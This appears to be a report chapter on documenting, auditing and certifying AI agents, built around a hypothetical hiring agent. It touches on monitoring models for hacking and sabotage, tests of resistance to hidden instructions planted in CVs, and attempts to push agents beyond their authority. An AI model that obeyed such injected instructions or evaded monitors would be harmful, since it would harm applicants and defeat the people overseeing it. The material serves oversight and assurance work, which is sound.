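Shorter documents can help. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) tested a short card on 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public. Each participant wrote two emails, each supporting or opposing a different AI system in a supermarket, using the card for one and a full report for the other.

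| Group | Email score with report (out of 5) | Email score with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

Members of the public wrote better emails with the card than either group of professionals did with the report, although they scored lowest when everyone had the card. Some participants thought the card had too little detail, and 30% of the members of the public preferred the report.

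Two of the researchers marked the emails without knowing which document each writer had used. They marked how clearly and specifically each email argued from the information provided, not whether it reached the right conclusion. Someone given a card that left out a serious risk could still have written an excellent email. The experiment is therefore good evidence for short documents, but it doesn't address the charge that the cards are marketing, which concerns who chooses their contents.

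### Building a layered document

In *layered documentation*, a developer keeps one set of results and uses it to write a different document for each kind of reader. This makes the documents easier to check, because a regulator with the full results can see what the developer left out of the notice given to an applicant.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a working system that shows researchers and policymakers the same benchmark records in different forms. If a record lacks settings needed to repeat a test, the research view lists them, while the summary view reads, "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

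Of about 50,000 distinct results in their collection, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Every result on agent benchmarks lacked the evaluation plan and the limits on the test. A clearer summary can show readers that this information is missing but can't supply it, so the vendor has to start documenting the test when running it.

The hiring vendor could proceed as follows:

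1. **Record each result once.** The record needs the date, the agent's version and settings, the test cases, and the names of those who ran the test and judged the answers. Each result gets a permanent number. Sidhpurwala and colleagues propose doing the same for safety hazards, as the software industry does for security flaws, so that people can tell which fault an update fixes.
2. **Assemble the full file for regulators and auditors.** It should include tests that went badly and tests the vendor abandoned. In the EU, much of this can also go into the technical file that the AI Act requires.
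3. **Write the deployer's version around configuration and limits.** The employer needs to know which settings the results depend on and which jobs they cover. It can put some of these limits into a policy card, with software to enforce them.
4. **Write the user's summary and the affected person's notice around their decisions.** A result belongs in these documents if it could change what the reader does.
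5. **Try the short versions on readers.** The vendor can ask recruiters which CVs they would open, and people outside the company what they would do after a rejection. If they get it wrong, the vendor should rewrite the text.
6. **Flag old results after an update.** When the agent changes, the result numbers show which statements in every version rest on tests of the previous one.

A language model could draft the shorter versions, but someone should check each sentence against the records. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write model and data cards from research papers, and found a trade-off between completing the card and staying faithful to the source. A model asked to fill every field may invent a limit that nobody tested.

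### One finding in four versions

The vendor's safety case includes a test in which version 3 of the agent discarded 12 of 1,000 qualified applicants. Suppose that 40 of the 1,000 had gained their experience abroad, and that the agent discarded 3 of them. The vendor could present this finding in four ways:

| Reader | Draft | What the reader loses |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator or auditor | "Result 31, 14 September 2026. Version 3, default settings, English-language warehouse applications. The agent discarded 12 of 1,000 applicants whom experienced recruiters had judged qualified (1.2%; 95% upper bound 1.9%). Experience gained abroad: 3 of 40 (7.5%; upper bound 18%). Case files attached." | Anything the applicants could have added about their experience |
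| Deployer (the employer) | "On default settings, version 3 may discard up to 2 in 100 qualified warehouse applicants. Do not assume this limit holds for people with experience abroad: the agent discarded 3 of the 40 we tested. Have a recruiter read their applications, and keep the two-day hold on." | The case files, and with them the chance to check whether the test used the employer's own idea of "qualified" |
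| User (the recruiter) | "The agent sometimes discards qualified people, especially those with experience abroad. Open their CVs before the two-day hold ends." | The error rates and the number of people tested |
| Affected person (the applicant) | "We use an AI agent to screen applications. In a September 2026 test, it discarded 12 of 1,000 qualified people, including 3 of the 40 with experience abroad. If we reject you, write to our recruitment manager at the address below and a person will read your application again." | The margin of error, the settings used in the test and what happened to this person's own application |

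The group with foreign experience is so small that the agent's true error rate for it could be from about 2% to 18%. The regulator can work this out from the full file and require a larger test. The employer learns that the group was small, which is enough reason to have a recruiter read those applications. The recruiter sees only the word "especially". The word is accurate, since the agent discarded less than 1% of the other qualified applicants, but it doesn't show how much worse the agent is at judging applicants with foreign experience.

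The recruiter's version leaves out the overall error rate because recruiters could easily misread it. A recruiter checking discarded applications wants to know what share of them are mistakes, but the test measured the share of qualified applicants the agent discards. Suppose 1,000 qualified and 200 unqualified people apply, and the agent discards all the unqualified applicants and 12 qualified ones. About 6% of the discarded applications are then mistakes. If 5,000 unqualified people apply instead, that share falls to about 0.2%. The vendor can't calculate this share for every vacancy, so the employer would have to estimate it by re-reading a sample of the discarded applications.

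The applicant's notice gives counts instead of percentages. Bogucka and colleagues cite research in which people less comfortable with numbers understood risks better when they were written as "3 out of 10" than as "30%". The vendor can draft the notice, but the employer has to complete it, because only the employer knows whether it kept the default settings and who will re-read applications. If the employer has switched off the two-day hold or uses the agent for other jobs, the test figures may not apply, and the notice should make that clear. An applicant who wants to know why the agent discarded their application still needs the individual reasons discussed in the previous section.

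The vendor will be tempted to cut the words about experience abroad from the notice, since 12 in 1,000 looks much better on its own. The notice would still be accurate, but an applicant who had worked abroad would lose the best reason to ask for a second reading. The vendor can leave out a margin of error or a test setting to keep a document short, but not a finding that would change what the reader does. If the notice includes the result number, a regulator can compare the notice with the full file and spot the omission.

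## Having outsiders audit the evidence

The hiring vendor writes both the full file and the notice, so comparing them can't reveal a test the vendor left out of both. An auditor can search the vendor's own systems for missing tests and repeat some of the recorded ones. The auditor can then tell people who will never see the file how much to trust it. How useful that opinion is depends largely on the terms the vendor and the auditor agree on before the work begins.

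### The terms of an audit

| Term | What would suit a vendor that wants a good report | What an employer could rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Version 3 on default settings | The settings customers actually use, including those without the two-day hold |
| Criteria | The vendor's own policy | A limit on wrongful rejections, fixed before testing |
| Access | A demonstration account and a summary of tests | Every test, including abandoned ones, and logs from live use |
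| Independence | A firm that helped design the hold | A firm with no stake in the product |
| Payment | The vendor pays and chooses the auditor again next year | Someone else pays, or at least chooses |
| Readers | The vendor decides after seeing the result | The board and regulator get the full report, and customers get a summary the auditor has approved |
| Expiry | None | The findings lapse when the model, the tools or the hold changes |

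*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes terms for auditing the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. It focuses mainly on harms such as cyberattacks, stolen models and agents that delete critical files, but most of its terms would also work for a hiring agent. Several of its authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models and would probably gain from wider auditing.

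The auditor would choose the measures and define success, preferably before seeing any results. The company could correct factual errors in the draft, and its objections would go on record. If the company refused access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

The company's board and senior executives would receive the full report, and in some cases regulators would too. The public would get a summary, with the auditor's statement that the summary is fair.

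Auditors should also state the conditions their findings depend on, and the findings should lapse when those conditions change. A yearly or half-yearly review may be enough for a company's management, but a new release or a serious incident should trigger its own review. A live product's behaviour can change within days, so it needs automatic monitoring. Auditors have not yet agreed on how large a change must be to require a new review.

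### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion after very different amounts of checking. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which show how much the auditor verified and how much they took on trust. The researchers' cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor takes on trust |
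|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company says about its training and procedures |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the system's internal workings, safety cases, incident records and staff in several departments | That the areas sampled are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving them |
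| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, including training data | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections by several teams | That nobody has found a wholly new way to evade the checks |

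An AAL-1 auditor of the hiring vendor would test version 3 and read the vendor's description of the two-day hold. At AAL-2, the auditor would rerun some of the vendor's tests, interview the staff who approved the release and confirm that customers have the version the vendor tested. An AAL-3 auditor would follow each release as it happened. At AAL-4, the auditor would assume the vendor might be running a second, undisclosed version and look for it.

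Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI because auditors can already do it. It can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. They acknowledge that some other professions would not call such limited work an audit.

The researchers recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. These companies run many models, some of them only internally, and an AAL-1 audit of one product reveals little about the rest. An AAL-2 auditor can also discover that a company reported only its best results or ignored its own release rules. As with the break-even rule, stronger evidence is more worthwhile when a mistake would do more harm. In January 2026, the researchers expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year, provided that companies and auditors agreed on methods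 and ways to protect trade secrets.

AAL-3 and AAL-4 are harder because the auditor has to establish that the evidence leaves nothing out. An employee could switch off a safety feature in moments or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. To rule out a secret training run, the auditor would have to account for the company's computing power, which is technically difficult. Auditors would also need a way to monitor the company continuously without exposing its secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AISI have tried a system that protects both the model and the tests, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

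The researchers thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon. They compared AAL-4 to checking compliance with an arms control treaty and suggested that the United States and China might need that level to verify an agreement on AI safety. An employer buying a hiring agent would rarely need that much certainty.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic and OpenAI

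METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk of sabotage from two of its older models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to Brundage and colleagues, METR examined Anthropic's methods and its evidence about the models, including test results, details of how people used them and descriptions of the safeguards. They count the review among the first audits at AAL-1, a level at which the auditor still relies heavily on the company's own statements.

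METR also read the unredacted version of a related safety document, so it could say publicly whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. This helps readers judge the company's reasons for withholding evidence, but not how strong the evidence is. Another evaluator would need the same access to check the redacted parts.

METR's analysis of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex-Max, another older model, included a forecast of what OpenAI's later models would be able to do, based partly on what OpenAI had privately told METR about its plans. Readers could test the released model themselves, but for the forecast they had to rely on METR's judgment of those private statements.

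A regulator deciding whether a developer's safeguards are adequate would want to see this kind of withheld evidence. An employer choosing a hiring agent needs it less, because a report on sabotage doesn't show how often an agent built on the model rejects qualified applicants.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements.

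Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four "layers of controls and audits" in the text:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. It also ensures that the models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
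3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The wording of the third layer leaves a gap in the criteria, because the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer builds a monitor to catch half of all attempted cyberattacks. If it catches half, it is operating as intended, and the auditor could truthfully report this without asking whether half is enough.

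The companies have since agreed on dates, according to a White House statement reported by Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. These commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

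The auditors may therefore start a month before there are any standards to audit against. They could use the time to point out weaknesses in the drafts. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later have to judge controls it helped shape.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could keep the promise with audits of very different rigour, and customers would not know how much to trust either. Desai is particularly concerned about firms that audit controls they helped design, and about customers who mistake a narrow finding for approval of the whole system.

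Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. The proposed remedies include minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation, which would probably favour firms like Schellman over newer research groups. Readers can still confirm the gap in the accord's text, which requires an independent auditor without defining one. The accord's supporters could reply that loose wording lets companies start now, while standards for AI auditors are still developing. Each audit report would then need to state what the accord leaves out, including the auditor's qualifications and financial ties.

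### Independence at the US government's testing centre

A government tester doesn't depend on fees from the companies it examines, but politicians control its budget and appoint its leaders. The US testing centre CAISI, whose attacks on an upgraded Claude model were described earlier, is part of the Commerce Department and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

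Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, two former officials described an informal arrangement for the centre's officials to report to a White House office.

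Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It also has no permanent leader. The director hired in April lost the job within days, and the successor resigned after a few months.

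Neither story reports that the White House has changed a finding. But the centre has stopped publishing its research, so outsiders would have little chance of noticing if the White House did. Congress began asking about this in August. The government's method of review is also hard to examine. In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which the government reviews frontier systems. ABC News reports that the administration has not said how it will monitor whether companies carry out the accord.

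Brundage and colleagues would have private auditors do most of the auditing under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and that giving one institution all the oversight concentrates power. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after the Enron accounting scandal to supervise auditors of listed companies. An equivalent for AI would inspect auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. Several governments could appoint its board so that no single government controlled it. This would reduce political pressure, but the body would still need governments to give it legal powers, and it could not be ready by the December deadline.

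### Black-box or inside access

With *black-box access*, an auditor gives a system inputs and sees its outputs, much as a customer would. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of frontier AI had only this kind of access at the end of 2025. Companies favour it because it reveals few secrets. It also lets auditors test the product that people actually receive. For example, an auditor can apply for jobs with invented CVs to see how an employer's system treats applicants under its real settings.

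Inside access can spoil some tests. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a company notices when someone splits an attack across several accounts. If the company gives the auditor special accounts, its staff know whom to watch. The auditor needs ordinary accounts and protection from being sued or banned for breaking the terms of use.

But a black-box auditor can't find the tests that a vendor ran and didn't report. As calculated earlier, a vendor can make an inadequate agent look acceptable by running a 750-case test ten times and publishing only the best result. An auditor with access to the vendor's records would see the other nine runs. Inside access also lets an auditor test a model without its safety filters, which shows what could happen if the filters failed.

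Companies worry that auditors will leak their secrets. Businesses already manage this risk during mergers by having selected staff examine confidential material under controlled conditions. Someone auditing an AI agent could similarly work at the company's offices or on a monitored computer, and different auditors could see different parts of the system. The auditor's tests need protection too, because a developer that keeps the questions could train its next model on them.

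An auditor should use both methods on the hiring agent. The auditor can check the vendor's records to see whether the 2% error rate came from an honest test, and submit invented applications to see whether an employer has left the hold switched on.

### Who pays the auditor

The UK's assurance roadmap borrowed a model from accounting, in which an auditor examines one party for the benefit of another. The examined party usually pays the auditor. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, the auditor may want next year's contract. An AI evaluator may also fear losing access to the company's future models.

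Financial auditors limit this problem by capping the share of their income that comes from any one client, typically at 10% or 15%. Such a cap would be hard to meet in frontier AI because there are so few companies. A firm whose only work was auditing the accord's six signatories for equal fees would receive 16.7% of its income from each.

Brundage and colleagues consider funding audits through insurers, business customers, a fund run by a regulator, or a levy on the industry. Insurers have a strong reason to want accurate results because they pay for losses. But an insurer loses nothing if an agent wrongly rejects applicants who never find out and never sue, so this incentive doesn't cover every harm.

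A levy could be affordable. If 500 employers that use the hiring agent each paid $1,000, they would raise $500,000, which the researchers estimate is enough for an AAL-1 audit of a frontier system. Each employer would be tempted to let the others pay, so the vendor might have to add the charge to its licence fee. Someone other than the vendor would then need to choose the auditor, because an auditor chosen by the vendor would still have a reason to please it.

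There is little evidence about which of these arrangements works best, and Brundage and colleagues don't recommend one. They want the industry to make progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026, before more auditors depend on developers' fees. At AAL-3, they would not allow the company under audit to pay at all.

### One product or the whole company

A sound audit of one product can give a misleading picture of the company that makes it. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this happens, all of which could affect the hiring vendor:

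- The auditor examines the standard agent, but the vendor's largest customer has a special version without the two-day hold.
- The vendor gives the agent a new tool after the audit.
- The CV reader and the model each pass their tests, but together they reject people whose licence is on page three.
- The agent's login system is secure, but the database where the vendor stores applicants' files is not.

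Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should focus mainly on the company and place any product audit in that context. The argument is strongest for frontier developers, who may use their most powerful models internally before anyone outside knows the models exist.

But company-wide audits take longer and cost more than product audits, which could keep small vendors out of the market. They may also lack the evidence a customer needs. An employer that reads a favourable report on the vendor's management still doesn't know how often version 3 rejects qualified warehouse workers. An audit of the product is more useful for finding that out, provided that it covers the employer's settings. A company-wide audit helps with longer-term questions, such as whether the vendor is likely to report and repair faults.

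### When an audit gives credit to weak practice

Audits can make a badly run company look trustworthy. Auditors failed to prevent the collapses of Enron and the German payments company Wirecard. Accountants use the term "expectations gap" for the difference between the public's belief that an audit rules out fraud and the much weaker assurance the auditor has promised. An AI company could advertise that it has passed an audit without mentioning that the auditor spent three weeks on one product. In New York City, an employer can satisfy the hiring law with a published audit even if it shows a very low impact ratio.

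Supporters of audits can reply that companies would otherwise assess their own work, and that even a weak audit may find serious faults. These are good reasons to carry out limited audits, but weaker reasons to reward companies for them. Some have proposed protecting developers from certain lawsuits if they submit to an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad protection in return for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. For example, a rejected job applicant could lose the right to sue because of an audit in which nobody examined the hiring agent.

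An auditor can reduce the risk by stating the assurance level and exclusions beside the conclusion, including in the public summary. The report should also list serious faults that the company repaired during the audit. Brundage and colleagues expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before publication, which helps the people those problems would have harmed. But if the report describes only the repaired system, readers will think the company was more careful than it was.

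### A minimum standard for evaluators' contracts

The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR and seven other organizations founded in December 2025, has a standard called AEF-1 for outside evaluations of frontier AI. Evaluators helped to create it, so they have an interest in its terms, much as Schellman has in accreditation. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, AEF-1 covers several of the points on which the accord is silent:

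| Term | What AEF-1 adds | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and access | Readers learn what the evaluator examined and the limits on access | Whether that was enough for the claim |
| Criteria | The evaluator is free to choose the methods | Whether two evaluators' results are comparable |
| Independence and payment | The evaluator discloses conflicts of interest, and the fee can't depend on the result | The hope of another contract |
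| Readers | The report discloses limits on publication | What the unpublished evidence contains |
| Expiry | No rule that Brundage and colleagues mention | When readers should stop relying on the findings |

Most of these terms require disclosure. A brief black-box test could probably meet them if the evaluator disclosed its limits, and so could a report with most of its evidence redacted. The six companies could still write AEF-1 into the contracts they sign in December at little cost. Customers would then know who did each audit and how much the auditor saw. The findings would be more useful if the contracts also set a deadline for the audit and listed the changes that would require a new one.

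## Certifying an agent and reading the certificate

Each audit contract sets its own terms, so a customer has to know them to understand the auditor's report. Certification fixes most of these terms in advance. If the vendor of the hiring agent obtains a certificate under a published standard, an employer can look up what the agent had to do to pass.

In a certification scheme, a *standard* lists the requirements. The vendor and an *assessor* agree on the *object* to be certified, for example version 3 of the hiring agent on default settings, and the assessor checks it against the standard. An *accreditor* checks that the assessor is competent and independent. The certificate is valid for a fixed period, during which the assessor returns to check whether the object still meets the requirements. This is called *surveillance*. If the object no longer meets them, the assessor can suspend or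 withdraw the certificate.

A weakness in one part can make the others useless. Even a strict assessor won't look for wrongful rejections if the standard doesn't mention them, and a certificate for the vendor's scheduling tool is no evidence about the tool that screens CVs.

### A company, its controls or its product

An employer that asks a vendor for proof of trustworthiness may receive any of three documents.

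| | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | SOC 2 report | AIUC-1 certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The company's system for managing AI | The company's controls over its information systems | A named AI agent and the controls around it |
| Assessor | A certification body, usually with national accreditation | A licensed accountant | An auditor that AIUC accredits, and AIUC itself |
| Period | Three years, with yearly surveillance | Often the past 6 to 12 months | One year, with tests every three months |
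| What the hiring vendor could show with it | Somebody is responsible for the risk of wrongful rejection and reviews it | Only authorized staff could open applicants' files | The agent resisted attempts to make it send those files to strangers |

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organization. According to iTeh's *ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, a companion standard governs the bodies that certify organizations to it, including how they carry out surveillance and when they suspend or withdraw a certificate. The certification period is three years, according to startiso's *Module 5*, a training course.

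A SOC 2 report is an accountant's opinion, although companies often advertise it as a certificate. The American accountants' institute, AICPA, writes the criteria, and licensed independent accountants apply them (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, so it is stronger evidence.

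A vendor could do well on both of these and still sell an agent that ignores page three of every CV, a fault that only testing the product would reveal.

### What AIUC-1 requires

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, in 2025. The July 2026 release has 51 current requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. AIUC reproduces the release's requirements and controls in its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system.

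The evidence depends on the requirement. One requirement is to prevent unauthorized tool use. For the hiring agent, an auditor could examine its tool restrictions, message limits, and records of past actions. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority, for instance by sending a rejection before the two-day hold ends. Other requirements call mainly for documents, such as a plan for responding to a security breach.

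The standard separates what a company should do from what it may do. A company may require a person's approval for sensitive actions, and a separate requirement to flag high-risk outputs for human review is optional. A certified hiring agent could therefore send every rejection without a recruiter seeing it.

The treatment of bias is also weaker than an employer might assume. In the July 2026 release, bias appears under safety, in a list of harmful outputs that also includes angry responses and offensive content. The standard suggests testing these outputs with ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI security testing, describes the society area as covering biased decisions and unequal effects on different groups, but that area's only two requirements in the July release concern cyberattacks and chemical, biological,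 radiological and nuclear weapons. An agent could write courteous messages to everyone and still discard far more qualified people with foreign experience than without it.

None of the published requirements sets a maximum error rate. But the vendor could add wrongful rejection to the list of risks the standard requires it to write, and outside testers would then have to examine that risk. An employer could ask for this before buying. AIUC publishes its requirements, so outsiders can see what the standard omits and make specific requests like this one.

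### Tests every three months, an audit every year

Six requirements call for outside tests at least every three months. The tests cover resistance to attacks, harmful outputs, outputs outside the agent's purpose, risks on the vendor's own list, invented facts and misuse of tools. AIUC runs the tests, and an accredited auditor examines the controls. AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate.

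Mindgard reports that the automated tests use more than 5,000 attack scenarios, many of them variations on the same attack. If an agent withstood 5,000 independent attacks, the rule of three would put its failure rate for attacks of that kind below 0.06%. If the scenarios overlapped as much as the industrial maintenance questions described earlier, which had a design effect of 40, they would count as 125 independent attacks, and the limit would rise to 2.4%. Neither figure applies to attacks the testers didn't think of.

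Frequent testing matters because agents change. If a vendor replaces the model at a random time, the next quarterly test is on average six or seven weeks away. An employer that receives 5,000 applications a month would process about 7,500 in the meantime. With one test a year, the average wait would be six months, and the employer would process 30,000 applications before the test.

The standard also requires the company to decide which changes need formal approval. Its examples include a new model and a 10% shift in test performance. If the hiring agent went from discarding 2% of qualified applicants to discarding 3%, its success rate would fall by only about 1%, but it would discard 50% more qualified people. The vendor should set a much tighter limit for that error.

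Mindgard found no published procedure for an agent that fails a quarterly test, so a customer can't tell how long the vendor has to fix the problem or whether the certificate remains valid in the meantime. An employer could contractually require the vendor to report a failed test within a few days.

### The joint offering with AICPA

In October 2026, AICPA and AIUC announced an assurance certification that they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026).

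The combination makes sense because an agent depends on ordinary systems. Applicants' files aren't safe if any employee of the vendor can download them, even if the hiring agent resists every hidden instruction. Without the combination, an employer would also have to compare two reports to find out whether they cover the same product.

"Comprehensive" is too strong for the hiring case, because neither SOC 2 nor AIUC-1 requires anyone to measure how many qualified applicants an agent rejects. "Business risk" also mainly means risk to the companies that sell and use agents, so it includes an applicant's loss only if that becomes a loss to those companies. Unless the new offering changes who runs the AIUC-1 tests, it does not address the main criticism of that standard.

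### Who chooses the agent, the auditor and the tests

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser objects that the vendor decides too much. AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so the vendor chooses which product to certify and which tools and data to include. The hiring vendor could certify an agent that only books interviews and then advertise itself as certified. The vendor also chooses its auditor, who may want repeat business.

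AIUC has several roles that other schemes keep separate. It writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Schellman, the first authorized auditor, has national accreditation to certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, but its authority to audit against AIUC-1 comes from AIUC.

Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit rating agencies, whose fees came from the companies they rated. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict because losses on certified agents would hurt their insurance business. The summary of Zeno.FM's *AIUC-1*, a podcast with co-founder Rajiv Dattani, adds that the tests can't become a formality because an agent either passes thousands of them or doesn't.

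The first reply is only partly convincing. Mindgard points out that AIUC is not a licensed insurer. AIUC designs and prices policies for one and earns commission, some of which may depend on the size of the claims. Large claims could therefore reduce AIUC's income, but the insurer would pay them. The second reply shows that an auditor has little room to be lenient about a test result, but it doesn't address AIUC's own discretion in selecting the attacks and reviewing the results.

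AIUC was more cautious in its submission to the Financial Stability Board. It disclosed its commercial interest and wrote that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgment. It also warned that reliance on a few assurance providers or testing methods could make many institutions wrongly confident at the same time. That is a fair answer to the criticism that AIUC oversells its certificate, but AIUC still has a conflict of interest. It could reduce that conflict by having a national body accredit the auditors and a separate laboratory run the tests.

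### Lessons from Common Criteria and SOC reports

Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, gives buyers more say. A government or a group of customers can write a *protection profile*, which lists the threats a type of product must withstand and the conditions in which people will use it. The vendor then writes a *security target* that describes the product, its exact configuration and the vendor's security claims. A licensed laboratory evaluates the product, and a national body issues the certificate.

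The scheme's assurance levels, from EAL1 to EAL7, describe how deeply the laboratory examined the product, much like the four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI audits. A higher level means stronger evidence for the claims, but the claims may be modest. Microsoft's Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in 2002 under a profile that assumed well-managed, non-hostile users and only casual attempts to break in. The certificate was accurate, but it provided little assurance about the security of a computer connected to the internet.

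An association of employers could write a similar profile for hiring agents. It might allow no more than 4 wrongful rejections per 1,000 qualified applicants, require separate results for people with experience abroad, and assume that some CVs contain hidden instructions. Vendors that wanted this certificate could not choose easier requirements. However, a deep evaluation can take months and applies only to the version the laboratory examined, so a customer who installs the next update may no longer have the certified product. AIUC-1's quarterly tests suit a frequently changing agent better, so the association might combine its own requirements with AIUC's timetable.

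SOC reports can inform different readers. A vendor gives the detailed SOC 2 report to customers and others who know enough to interpret it. A Type 2 report describes the system, the auditor's tests and the results, including any controls that failed. It can also list what customers must do for the vendor's controls to work, which for the hiring agent could include leaving the two-day hold turned on.

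A SOC 3 report is a shorter version of a SOC 2 report that anyone may read. It gives the auditor's opinion but leaves out the detailed tests and results. An applicant could use one to check that an auditor had examined how the vendor protects personal data. It would not help the applicant decide whether to contest a rejection, because it covers security and does not assess the agent's decisions.

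AICPA is revising the criteria for SOC 2 and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027, according to *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026). *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports a second proposal, on how a company must describe the system in its report. Employers that buy agents have a reason to comment on the second proposal, because a vague description could leave them unsure whether the auditor examined the agent.

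### Six questions to ask about a certificate

Companies often announce certificates in terms too broad to show what the assessor examined. In May 2026, Fieldguide announced that its "Field Agents" had achieved AIUC-1 certification and described itself as the first certified AI platform for audit and advisory work (Fieldguide, 2026). In November, BlackLine called itself the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026). A customer of either company would need the certificate or the audit report to find out which agents, tools and versions the certification covers.

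Suppose the hiring vendor's website says "AIUC-1 certified", and an employer asks for the documents in March 2027. The employer could go through them like this:

| Question | What the documents show | What the employer should make of it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the assessor certify? | Version 3 of the screening and scheduling agent | The vendor's separate agent for searching CV databases has no certificate |
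| In which configuration? | Default settings, with the hold on and access to a CV reader, outgoing email and a calendar | The employer's connection to its email archive is outside the certificate |
| Against which threats? | The July 2026 requirements, including hidden instructions, leaks and unauthorized actions | Nobody measured wrongful rejections, because the vendor had not put them on its list of risks |
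| When? | Issued on 1 October 2026; last tested on 5 January 2027 | The vendor replaced the model in February, so the certificate is valid but nobody has tested the current agent |
| Who examined it? | An auditor that the vendor chose; AIUC ran the tests | The employer should ask whether either of them helped to design the controls |
| What did they leave out? | Human approval of rejections, and settings that customers change | The employer has to test both itself |

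The employer can also check whether the vendor is in a public registry where the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a nonprofit, has listed companies with AIUC-1 certificates since June. Checking the registry helps expose a false claim of certification, but the employer still needs the audit report for the answers in the table. Zeltser also advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

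Some of the old results can still apply after the February update. If the vendor changed only the model, the block on early rejections works as before, because it is ordinary software outside the model. Resistance to hidden instructions depends heavily on the model, so it needs a new test. AIUC likewise recommends reassessing only the parts that a change affects, if someone can show that the rest is unaffected.

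The five parties could draw different conclusions from the same certificate:

| Party | May conclude | May not conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (the vendor) | Outsiders found the required controls in place and attacked version 3, which can support the security part of its safety case | The agent discards no more than 2% of qualified applicants |
| Deployer (the employer) | The agent met the standard's security requirements on default settings before the February update | The agent is safe with access to the email archive |
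| User (the recruiter) | Someone has examined the product | Today's shortlist is good |
| Regulator | The vendor had certain controls when the auditor looked | The agent complies with the law |
| Affected person (the applicant) | The vendor took some precautions against leaking personal data | The agent's rejection was correct |

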